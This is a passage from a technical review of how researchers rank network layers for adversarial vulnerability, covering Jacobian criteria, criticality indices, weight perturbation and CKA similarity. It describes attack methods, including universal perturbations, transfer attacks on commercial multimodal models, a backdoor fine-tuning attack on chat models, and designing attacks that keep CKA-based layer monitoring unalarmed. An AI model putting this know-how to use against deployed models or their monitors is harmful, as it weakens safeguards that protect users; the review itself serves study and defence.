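rescaled to the permitted size. Here $\psi_r$ acts on each entry separately, and $1/p + 1/p' = 1$. With $p = q = 2$, each round simply multiplies $\delta$ by $J_\ell^{\top} J_\ell$, which enlarges the most stretched direction more than the others until it dominates. For layer 2 of the cat-and-dog network, this matrix multiplies the first number by 100 and leaves the second alone. Starting from $(1, 1)$, two rounds give $(10000, 1)$, which points almost entirely along $x_1$. The singular value is 10, compared with 2 for layer 1.

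The Jacobian for one layer of VGG-19 and 64 pictures would take about 30 terabytes to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid storing it by using standard software to compute the products $J_\ell v$ and $J_\ell^{\top} v$ directly. To build a universal perturbation, they sum $\lVert J_\ell(x)\,\delta \rVert_q^q$ over a batch. If the "layer" is the error and there is only one picture, the Jacobian is a single row. If the change to each pixel is also limited, the solution is the sign of the gradient, which is Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack.

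The singular value ignores what later layers do with the movement, so it favours layer 2 in the example, even though the movement there does no damage. To first order, the damage is $g_\ell \cdot J_\ell\,\delta$, which combines how far the layer moves with how much the error depends on that movement. By the chain rule, this product is the same at every layer for a given $\delta$. Any real advantage of targeting one layer over another must therefore come from something the first-order approximation omits, such as large changes or the need to fool many pictures or several models.

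In Khrulkov and Oseledets's experiments, the singular value was a poor guide to the best layer within a network. Of the four VGG-19 layers they list, the one with the smallest value (785) had the highest fooling rate, 60%. The layer with the largest value (3,064) reached 52%, and a layer at 1,275 reached only 33%. In ResNet50, the first layer reached 44% with a value of 60, while a late layer with a value of 139 reached 34%. Layers near the input generally produced better patterns than layers near the output.

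Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values may be more useful for comparing whole networks. ResNet50 had much smaller values than the two VGG networks, and its best fooling rate was the lowest of the three. They also write that VGG-19, which was the easiest to fool, generally had larger values than VGG-16. But VGG-19 has the smaller value in all four layers that they list for both networks.

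Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, adapted the method to change only 5% of the pixels. They tried different layers together with other settings and kept the combination with the best fooling rate, rather than choosing the layer by its singular value. The search took 765 GPU-hours for nine models. Lower layers again worked best. In both vision transformers they tested, which process pictures as a series of patches, the first layer worked best.

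They also found that $q = 1$ worked best for all nine models, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets had found a peak near $q = 5$ for VGG-19. A small $q$ gives more weight to moving many units a little, and a large $q$ gives more weight to moving a few units a lot. The measure of how far a layer moves therefore depends on $q$, even for a single layer. Other researchers have since used the same idea to find trigger phrases for language models.

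### Feature weakness and the criticality index

A late layer can have a large singular value merely because earlier layers have already amplified the change. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, try to isolate each layer's own contribution. CLAT is a method for making image classifiers more resistant by retraining only a few layers, and it needs a quick way to choose them. Gopal and colleagues first define the feature weakness of layer $i$:

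$$W(F_i) = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\,\sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \lVert F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\rVert_2\right]$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $i$ and $N_i$ is the number of units in it. The supremum (sup) is the furthest that any permitted change can move the hidden state, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages this over inputs. Unlike the Jacobian criterion, the definition uses changes of their actual size, so it doesn't assume that the network is linear. The criticality index is the ratio of one layer's weakness to that of the layer before:

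$$C_i = \frac{W(F_i)}{W(F_{i-1})}$$

An index above 1 means that the worst-case disturbance grows at that layer, and an index below 1 means that it shrinks. Suppose a network has four layers with these weaknesses:

| Layer | Feature weakness | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 (not a ratio) |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.11 |

An attacker can disturb layer 4's output the most, but nearly all of that disturbance was already present in layer 3's output. Layer 3 tripled the disturbance it received, so it has the highest index and CLAT would retrain it.

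Layer 1 has no layer before it, and Gopal and colleagues set its index equal to its weakness. Multiplying all the indices up to a layer then gives that layer's weakness, but layer 1's index is not comparable with the others. If every hidden state were expressed in units a hundred times smaller, the weaknesses would be 2, 3, 9 and 10. The indices of layers 2 to 4 would stay the same, but layer 1's index would rise to 2, moving the layer from last place to second. Dividing layer 1's weakness by the size of the input change, measured in the same way, would make its index a proper ratio.

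Gopal and colleagues nevertheless include layer 1 in their ranking, and it appears among the five most critical layers on CIFAR-10 for DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and two wide versions of ResNet. These rankings are not good evidence that the first layer is fragile.

Computing the index exactly would require a separate search for the worst input change at each layer. Gopal and colleagues instead run one ordinary attack on the output, pass the original and attacked pictures through the network, and record how much each layer's activations change. For DenseNet-121, this took 2.6 seconds with ten pictures, compared with 67 seconds for one round of adversarial training. The four top-ranked layers were the same with ten pictures as with a hundred. When they repeated the calculation over a thousand times per network with different pictures, the top five changed in fewer than 5% of cases.

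This consistency shows that the choice of pictures matters little. The output attack may still fall well short of the worst case at each layer, since a biased estimate can be just as stable. Retraining the layers selected by the ranking made networks more resistant than retraining random layers, which gives the ranking some independent support.

*Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) similarly compares neighbouring layers of language models. It sets the hidden states of the context tokens to zero after one layer, runs the remaining layers, and measures how far the output probabilities shift. The score is the relative change in this shift from one layer to the next. The method has the advantage of following the disturbance through to the output, but zeroing a hidden state is a far larger change than most attackers could make.

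### Changing the weights instead

Other researchers change a layer's weights and measure how much the network's performance drops. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to the random weights it had before training, or gave it freshly drawn random weights. They called the layer ambient if the accuracy barely changed and critical otherwise.

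In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to the random weights it had before training was harmful only at the first layer. In VGG networks, the critical layers (those where resetting was harmful) were also near the input. In ResNets, they were spread out, and each group of blocks behaved rather like a small VGG. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the layer was critical.

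Zhang and colleagues distinguish this kind of robustness from resistance to altered inputs, and one of their experiments shows that the two can differ. They took a ResNet whose blocks tolerated random weights and randomly replaced some of them each time the network ran. This raised accuracy under a weak one-step attack from 13% to 71%, but under a stronger attack only from 0.3% to about 10%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, bring adversarial inputs into the definition. Their Module Robust Criticality (MRC) is

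$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon\lVert\theta_i\rVert} R(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\theta_i$ for those of layer $i$, and $R$ for the error on inputs chosen to be as damaging as possible. The score is how much this error can rise if someone changes one layer's weights in the worst way. The permitted change is a fixed fraction of the size of the layer's weights, 10% in the experiments, so layers with large and small weights are comparable. Searching for the worst inputs and the worst weights together would be slow. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate the adversarial inputs once and keep them fixed while they search for the weight change.

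In a ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from 0.09 for a layer in the second group of blocks to 12.94 for one in the last group. The weight changes lowered accuracy under attack by about 3 percentage points for the first layer and 53 for the second. Another layer in the last group also had a 53-point drop but a different score. Accuracy under attack started at only about 54%, so it could not fall much further for either of these last two layers, but the error still distinguished them.

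A late layer scored highest, which is compatible with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that resistance on CIFAR-10 depends on the early layers. Changing a late layer may destroy resistance even if training that layer could not have created it.

MRC is closer to injection than to an attack through the input. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W\,h$ to the result. This amounts to injecting a disturbance, except that the same $\Delta W$ applies to every input.

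Scores for single layers also can't be added up to predict the effect of changing several layers at once. Zhang and colleagues found that a network could tolerate having many of its layers reset one at a time but fail when those layers were all reset together. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack was 53.7% after retraining the lowest-scoring layer on ordinary pictures and 52.5% after retraining the two lowest-scoring layers. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) tested another weight-based measure, the size of the error's gradient with respect to a layer's weights. It failed to predict where to place small trainable modules in new language models.

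### Where the rankings break down

Most of these measures depend on the size of the hidden states, which varies from layer to layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), a study of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, warns that the growth of hidden states with depth can strongly influence sensitivity estimates, and it tracks their average size to correct for this.

The criticality index has a related problem, because it depends on the number of units in a layer. If each of $N$ units moves by the same amount $a$, the total movement has length $a\sqrt{N}$. Feature weakness divides this length by $N$, which gives $a/\sqrt{N}$, so layers with more units look less fragile. In a typical ResNet, the image's height and width halve between groups of blocks and the number of channels doubles, so the number of units halves. This multiplies the index by about 1.4 each time, even if the typical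 unit moves no further than before.

In transformers, the size of the hidden state also has a real effect on how disturbances spread. Before each attention or MLP block, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give its Jacobian as

$$J = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{h h^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $S$ is the typical size of an entry of $h$. The step removes any part of the disturbance that points along the hidden state and divides the rest by $S$. A disturbance of fixed length therefore has a tenth of the effect on the next block if the hidden state is ten times as large. But the skip connection carries the original disturbance past the block in full.

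Jaca and colleagues measured how disturbances grow or shrink inside two small language models, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 3.8 billion. MLP blocks later in the network stretched disturbances more. But across whole layers, a small disturbance grew in the first few, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Ranking layers by the Jacobian of each MLP block would therefore favour late layers, while comparing the disturbance before and after each layer would favour early ones. The disturbances were not adversarial, so an attacker's might behave differently.

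Giving every layer a change of the same length removes some of the distortion. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) did this at six layers of a language model in 72 cases, pushing each hidden state towards its value in a clean run. The model's margin improved by an average of 0.023 at layer 40, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. The improvement at layer 54 was still about twenty times that at layer 40, and the effect did not simply increase with depth. But choosing equal lengths also affects the comparison, because the same change is relatively smaller in a larger hidden state.

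Large changes cause a different problem because a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it is computed, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes. The approximation was excellent for the tiny disturbances that Jaca and colleagues used. Making the initial disturbance ten times as large made its effect in the middle layers about 9.8 times as large. With even smaller disturbances, rounding errors dominated the results. An attacker can't count on the same accuracy when replacing whole tokens.

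Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit's input is −0.05, its gradient is zero, so it counts as harmless under a gradient-based measure. But raising the input by 0.5 can switch the unit on. Feature weakness can capture this if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, although a ranking at one value of $\varepsilon$ may not hold at another.

Gradients can also vanish because part of the network is saturated, or so close to an extreme value that small changes hardly affect it. In an attention block, this happens when nearly all the attention goes to one token. When two tokens share attention equally, the relevant derivative is 0.25, but when they split it 99.9% to 0.1%, the derivative is about 0.001. Jaca and colleagues found that attention in their main model was spread widely enough to keep the gradients from vanishing.

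When a classifier is very confident of the right answer, the gradient of the usual training error is close to zero at every layer. This shrinks all the layers' scores together, so it need not change the ranking for that input, but an average over many inputs will mostly reflect the few the model was unsure about. Averages can also hide differences between inputs that matter to an attacker. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) altered problems without changing their meaning and compared cases where the language model Mistral changed its answer with cases where it did not. When the answer changed, the internal divergence was about 1.7 times as large at layer 4 and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

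In gradient masking, a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though damaging inputs exist. Kuvshinova and colleagues' attack fooled EfficientNet-B3 on only 15% of pictures, compared with 89% for DenseNet161. They call EfficientNet the most robust design they tested, but suggest that parts of its architecture restrict the flow of gradients. If so, the attack may have done poorly partly because damaging inputs were hard to find, rather than absent. Gopal and colleagues tested for masking by attacking their networks with pictures built using other networks. These attacks were weaker than direct ones, as expected if the direct gradients are informative.

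The shortcut for the criticality index can differ from the exact index, because an attack on the output need not be the worst attack on any hidden layer. In the cat-and-dog network, the worst input changes of size 0.1 move layer 1 by 0.2 and layer 2 by 1.0, so the exact index of layer 2 is 5, meaning it strongly amplifies changes. The best attack on the output changes only $x_2$, which moves layer 1 by 0.2 and layer 2 by 0.1. The shortcut therefore gives an index of 0.5, as if layer 2 dampened changes. The shortcut is arguably more useful here, since the movement it misses does no damage, but it doesn't measure the index as defined.

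The gap between the two may be especially wide in large language models. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) analysed the Jacobians of three such models and found that, with increasing depth, the models funnel disturbances into a small fraction of the available directions. If only a few directions survive, testing a layer with a disturbance that was not chosen for it may greatly understate how far an attacker could move it. Gopal and colleagues caution that feature weakness may be imprecise for networks that mix different types of layer, such as vision transformers. They also treat the derivatives of each hidden state as uniform when deriving feature weakness from a measure of curvature, which ignores some of the differences between layers that a ranking should capture.

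## How do comparisons of internal representations rank layers?

Gradients and Jacobians describe how a network would respond to a tiny change. Researchers can instead run the network with and without a change, record the hidden states at each layer and score how similar they are. This needs no derivatives and works for changes of any size, including replacing whole tokens. Choosing the score is difficult because two sets of hidden states can be alike in one respect and very different in another.

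### Cosine divergence and CKA

The simpler of the two common scores is cosine divergence. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for the clean input and $\tilde h_\ell$ the one for the altered input, then

$$D_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot \tilde h_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert_2\,\lVert \tilde h_\ell\rVert_2}$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, so it is unaffected by hidden states growing with depth. A language model has one hidden state per token at each layer, so Labiosa and colleagues first average these over the tokens. They describe each model's divergence curve by its slope across layers and its recovery rate, which is the share of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the last layer. If the divergence starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.1, the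 recovery rate is 0.75. In some models the divergence spikes early and later layers suppress it, while in others it builds up towards the output.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way of comparing networks. Let $X$ be a table with one row per input, containing that input's hidden state, and let $Y$ be a second table for the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

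$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator equals the sum of $(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$ over all pairs of inputs $i$ and $j$. CKA therefore measures whether inputs that are similar in $X$ are also similar in $Y$. Because it compares these similarities rather than the hidden states themselves, $X$ and $Y$ can have different widths. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either table doesn't change it.

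Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances deliberately. Some earlier measures also ignored any stretching of individual directions. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures give every representation the same score when the hidden state has at least as many entries as there are inputs, which makes them useless in that case. CKA avoids this problem, and it correctly matched the layers of networks trained from different random starting weights.

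Cosine divergence and CKA can disagree. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that rotating all the hidden states together can produce a large cosine divergence while CKA stays near 1.

Cosine divergence and CKA are both insensitive to small changes. If an attack moves a hidden state sideways by 10% of its length, the cosine divergence is about 0.005. If it moves the state by 1%, the divergence is only about 0.00005, because small divergences scale with the square of the change. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses a CKA threshold to measure how deep a system prompt's effect reaches into a model, proves similarly that CKA departs from 1 only in proportion to the square of the change. A threshold on either score can therefore exclude layers where a small change does real damage.

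### Three comparisons that use the same formula

A CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing what the two tables contain. Researchers use it for three different comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input against attacked input | Model and layer | The attack has rearranged this layer's hidden states |
| One layer against another | Model and inputs | The model reorganises its information between these layers |
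| One model against another | Inputs | The models represent these inputs differently |

Unlike the comparison of clean and attacked inputs, the other two comparisons can be made before any attack exists, but their scores are then only predictions of where one might succeed. Comparisons between models are mainly relevant to whether attacks transfer. For example, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared all 91 pairs among 14 language models, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) used CKA to compare image networks and help assess the risk of transferred attacks.

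### Change points between neighbouring layers

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compared the layers of a single model to predict which ones fine-tuning would affect most. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For each layer, they averaged its CKA with the $k$ layers before it and the $k$ layers after it:

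$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k\\ j\neq 0}}^{k} \mathrm{CKA}(X_\ell, X_{\ell+j})$$

The main experiments used $k = 2$. A low $\delta_\ell$ marks a change point, a layer whose hidden states are unlike those of nearby layers. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the clearest shift came between layers 8 and 14, and little changed after layer 15.

To find out which layers fine-tuning had affected, they restored five neighbouring layers of the fine-tuned model at a time to their original versions and measured the error on test data. A high error meant that the model depended on what those layers had learned. They compared this ranking with the CKA ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is −1 for exactly opposite rankings. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the correlation was between −0.83 and −0.88 on five datasets. Across five models and the same datasets, it ranged from −0.51 to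 −0.97. The layers with the largest shifts before fine-tuning were therefore usually those whose fine-tuning mattered most.

Liu and colleagues call these layers "data-oblivious" because the ranking doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data. Computing CKA still requires some text, but different test sets gave similar curves. Their own comparison contradicts their claim that the layers are intrinsic to the model's architecture. The base version of LLaMA-2-7B has the same architecture as the chat version, but its correlations were only between −0.31 and 0.15. The pattern seems to depend on the training that turned the base model into a chat model.

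The correlations are also probably inflated by smoothing. When researchers replace layers in groups of five, groups centred on neighbouring layers share four layers, so both curves are smooth and there are far fewer independent comparisons than layers. With groups of three, the correlation for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat remained but weakened from −0.84 to −0.70 on one dataset and from −0.84 to −0.64 on another.

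Liu and colleagues then used the ranking for defence. In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data so that the model misbehaves when a hidden trigger appears. Liu and colleagues repeated such an attack with five layers frozen, so that fine-tuning could not change them. The table gives the share of harmful requests whose replies received the worst possible score from a GPT-4 judge.

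| Model | No layers frozen | Five smallest shifts frozen | Five largest shifts frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the change-point layers worked best in all three models, although freezing the other five layers also helped a good deal. With a different trigger, the advantage in Phi-3-mini grew from 9 percentage points to 30. The experiment didn't compare the change-point layers with random layers or with other layers at a similar depth. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the layers with the smallest shifts were probably mostly in the second half of the network, so the result may partly show that earlier layers matter more to a backdoor. The attack also works by changing the weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same layers are good targets for someone who can change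 only the input.

### Similarity to the final layer

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used CKA to choose target layers for an attack on multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. Their surrogates were versions of CLIP, which has one network for pictures and another for captions, trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. Earlier attacks mostly pushed a picture's final-layer features towards those of another picture. Nie and colleagues suspected that this fitted the attack too closely to the surrogate, so they targeted several late layers at once.

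Their rule compares each layer with the last one in the same network:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{CKA}(X_\ell, X_{L})$$

where $L$ is the last layer. They keep an unbroken run of layers, ending at the last, over which $q_\ell$ stays high. The cut-off can differ from network to network, so the rule leaves room for judgement. The selected run was much longer in the largest surrogate than in the two smaller ones.

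The paper's ablation, which removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, supports using several late layers. Adding the selected picture layers raised average success against six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%. Five of the six became easier to fool, and the success rate for the sixth stayed at 76%. But the ablation doesn't test the selection rule, because it doesn't compare the layers chosen by CKA with another block of late layers. The last layer always has a CKA of 1 with itself, and its neighbours usually score high too, so almost any cut-off will pick a block of late layers. Using the last third of the network might work equally well.

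Nie and colleagues use CKA to choose layers with high similarity to the final layer, whereas Liu and colleagues use it to choose layers with low similarity to their neighbours. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, where little changes after layer 15, the two rules would probably select different layers. Nie and colleagues are looking for features that many models share, while Liu and colleagues are looking for the place where a model learns new behaviour. A high or low CKA score does not by itself show that a layer is vulnerable.

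### Clean text against corrupted text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared clean and altered inputs at every layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia articles and corrupted them in six ways:

- replacing characters at random
- replacing characters with neighbouring keys, as in typing errors
- replacing tokens at random
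- replacing words at random
- replacing words with synonyms
- shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text

CKA generally fell as the corruption became heavier. Character changes and typing errors lowered it most, and shuffling left it comparatively high.

Which corruption did more damage depended on the measure. Replacing 30% of characters changed GPT-2's continuation by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for replacing 30% of tokens. But replacing tokens did more harm to the model's ability to predict the text. Its average error per token rose from 3.9 on clean text to 8.6 with random tokens and 7.2 with random characters. CKA's ranking of the two corruptions therefore matched only one of the two measures.

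Chan and colleagues also compared random token changes with changes chosen by a version of HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. For each token the attack replaced, they put a random token at the same position in a second copy of the text, so the two copies differed only in which tokens were inserted. In GPT-2, with up to 30% of tokens replaced, the chosen tokens raised the prediction error to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for random ones, and gave lower CKA with the clean text. The effect on the output was consistent across six small models, but they compared CKA only in GPT-2.

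This is good evidence that a deliberate attack disturbs hidden states more than random noise does. It is weaker evidence about which layer is vulnerable, because a layer's CKA with the clean run, unlike the criticality index, includes all the damage inherited from earlier layers. A low score at a late layer may therefore have its cause much earlier. Chan and colleagues tested causes by activation patching, but they restored the outputs of single attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) rather than whole layers. Labiosa and colleagues patched whole layers and found that the layers with the largest divergence need not be the ones that cause the failure.

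### A successful attack that leaves CKA at 1

A small example shows how an attack can change every answer without changing CKA. Suppose that at some layer the hidden states for four clean inputs are

$$(10, 1),\quad (-10, 1),\quad (10, -1),\quad (-10, -1)$$

and the rest of the network gives the class "yes" if the second number is positive and "no" if it is negative. An attacker flips the sign of the second number for every input, so all four answers change.

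The columns already average zero. $X^{\top}X$ for the clean states and $Y^{\top}Y$ for the attacked states both have 400 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $Y^{\top}X$ has 400 and −4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The numerator of CKA is $400^2 + (-4)^2 = 160{,}016$, which equals the denominator, so CKA is exactly 1. The cosine between each clean state and its attacked version is $(100 - 1)/101 \approx 0.98$, so the cosine divergence is only about 0.02.

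Other changes to the same four states show that the scores can be wrong in both directions:

| Change to the hidden states | Effect on the answers | CKA | Average cosine divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the second number everywhere | All four change | 1 | 0.02 |
| Set the second number to 0 everywhere | Class information disappears | 0.99995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the first number in the last two states | None change | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

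By either score, the harmless change looks drastic and the two harmful ones look trivial.

CKA ignores reflections by design, so flipping the sign of a coordinate doesn't change its score. This makes sense when comparing two models, because the first coordinate in one needn't mean the same as the first coordinate in the other. But clean and attacked inputs go through the same model, and its later layers have fixed weights that respond to particular directions, so a flip can change the output. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes the general point that a similarity score stays at 1 under any transformation it ignores, while the network's error can vary greatly.

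The other reason is that CKA gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting CKA as a sum over directions, weighted by how much variation each explains. In the example, the first number contributes 160,000 to the total and the second only 16, so erasing the second number barely changes the CKA score. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that this weighting makes CKA insensitive to meaningful differences in directions with less variation.

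Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. The changes in CKA between the layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat tracked the three directions with the most variation, but not the top ten as a group. Removing those three directions at layer 12 made the model explain its reasoning about each option in a multiple-choice question, but removing them at layer 6 or layer 20 did not affect the final answers. So the largest directions can be important, but an attacker can also use the smaller ones.

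### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

CKA can also collapse because of a few unusual inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a set of hidden states and moved some of them a distance $c$ in one direction. They proved that as $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

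Here $S$ is the smaller of the two groups (moved or unmoved), $\rho$ is its share of the inputs, and $d$ is the effective number of directions in which the hidden states vary. If one input out of 10,000 moves, the first factor is about 0.0001. The other factors are usually small too, so CKA can drop close to 0 even though 9,999 hidden states are unchanged.

They confirmed this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by moving the hidden states of part of the data in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between categories. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still labeled more than 90% of both the original and the moved states correctly. They also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between layers. One network's scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. They could also make the first and last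 layers look highly similar with almost no loss of accuracy.

Davari and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should abandon CKA, and they note that these transformations may never arise in many applications. One or two unusual inputs are unlikely to explain Liu and colleagues' change points, which recurred on different datasets. But an attacker looks for the unusual cases that a measure handles badly. If a defender used CKA to decide which layers to monitor, an attacker could design an attack that keeps the score high.

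In language models, a few entries of the hidden state may have much larger values than the rest. To reduce their influence, Chan and colleagues removed the five entries that varied most before computing CKA. In the four-state example, removing the first number would correctly restore CKA to 1 for the harmless change. But CKA would also stay at 1 when the attacker flips the second number, because CKA ignores reflections. Cosine divergence on the remaining number would be 2, its maximum, revealing the attack. In a real model, though, nobody knows in advance which entries to remove, and the ones that vary most may be useful to the model.

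Another suggested replacement is orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates or reflects one set of hidden states to best fit the other and measures the remaining gap. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* found that this distance did well on most of the paper's tests. It gives more weight than CKA does to directions along which the hidden states vary less. It would also miss the flipped sign, since the fitting step would flip it back.

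### Too few inputs

CKA tends to be too high when hidden states have many entries and there are few inputs. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually almost at right angles, so in both tables each input looks similar only to itself, and CKA is high even if the tables have nothing else in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves for a simple random model that, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true similarity. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same kind of overestimate when using CKA to judge whether one language model derives from another.

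The usual correction removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) writes it as

$$H_{XY} = \lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2 - \frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2\lVert y_i\rVert^2 + \frac{T_X T_Y}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $T_X$ is the sum of the squared lengths $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$. The corrected score is $H_{XY}/\sqrt{H_{XX}H_{YY}}$, which can be negative. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used a related correction to compute CKA in small batches, so that the result would not depend on batch size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* instead shuffles which row of one table goes with which row of the other, to find out how high a score chance alone would produce.

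This matters for the layer studies because Liu, Nie and Chan and their colleagues all give the uncorrected formula. Chan and colleagues cut their passages to 128 tokens, while GPT-2's hidden states have 768 entries. If they computed CKA one passage at a time, their scores probably understate how much the corruption changed. Even with a correction for sample size, CKA can't detect reflections, because flipping a sign leaves every term in the corrected formula unchanged. The attack in the example would still score 1.

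### When the tokens no longer line up

Altering text can also misalign the rows being compared, which doesn't happen with pictures. A typing error can split one token into three, so every later token shifts by two places. Row 20 of the clean table no longer describes the same part of the text as row 20 of the altered one. Cutting both texts to the same length makes the tables the same size but doesn't realign their rows. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this misalignment for four of their six corruptions, all except token replacement and shuffling. The low CKA for character changes and typing errors may therefore reflect misaligned rows as well as damage inside the model. Their comparison of HotFlip with random tokens is more reliable, because both kinds of change keep the number of tokens the same.

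Averaging the hidden states over all tokens avoids matching positions, but the average depends on how many tokens there are. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared versions of 164 programming problems in different languages using the model CodeLlama-7B. With averaged cosine similarity, a statistical model based mainly on length explained 72% of the variation in scores, and Python seemed unusually similar to the other languages. With CKA on the separate tokens, the statistical model explained 13%, and Python seemed unusually different. An attack that adds tokens could therefore raise or lower averaged cosine divergence just by changing the length. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by using only the last token of each input, but this ignores changes elsewhere in the text.

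Better similarity scores may not be enough to rank layers, because they don't directly measure how the network uses its hidden states. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a benchmark that checked more than 20 similarity measures against differences in networks' outputs, and none was consistently the best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tests function more directly by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs. It found that CKA could differ considerably from this result and that CKA values had no intuitive meaning. A drop in CKA from 0.95 to 0.90 may therefore matter more at one layer than at another.

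## Do techniques built for image classifiers work on language models?

Most techniques from image classifiers work on language models, though some needed more changes than others. Wu and colleagues' method of shrinking the gradients that pass through a network's blocks needed almost no changes. The Jacobian criterion works once the search can handle words instead of pixels. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) did worse than an ordinary attack when applied directly, and helped only after researchers restricted it to one token. Layer rankings transferred worst, because good target layers in one kind of network were often poor targets in another.

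Moving from a convolutional image classifier to a transformer language model changes both the network and the input. In a convolutional network, each unit combines information from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, whereas attention in a transformer can combine information from anywhere in the input. An attacker can adjust pixels slightly but can only replace tokens. Researchers can study the change of network separately by using transformers that process images.

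### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has a hidden state for each patch of the image, and many have an extra one, the CLS token, which summarises the whole image. A layer number therefore doesn't fully specify the target, because the attacker can aim at the patches' hidden states, the CLS token or the intermediate vectors that the attention block computes.

The Skip Gradient Method of Wu and colleagues carries over easily because transformers also have skip connections. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, worked out the version for transformers. Each layer has an attention block $A$ and an MLP block $M$, each with its own skip connection, so the layer contributes this factor to the gradient:

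$$\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z'}\right)\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}\right)$$

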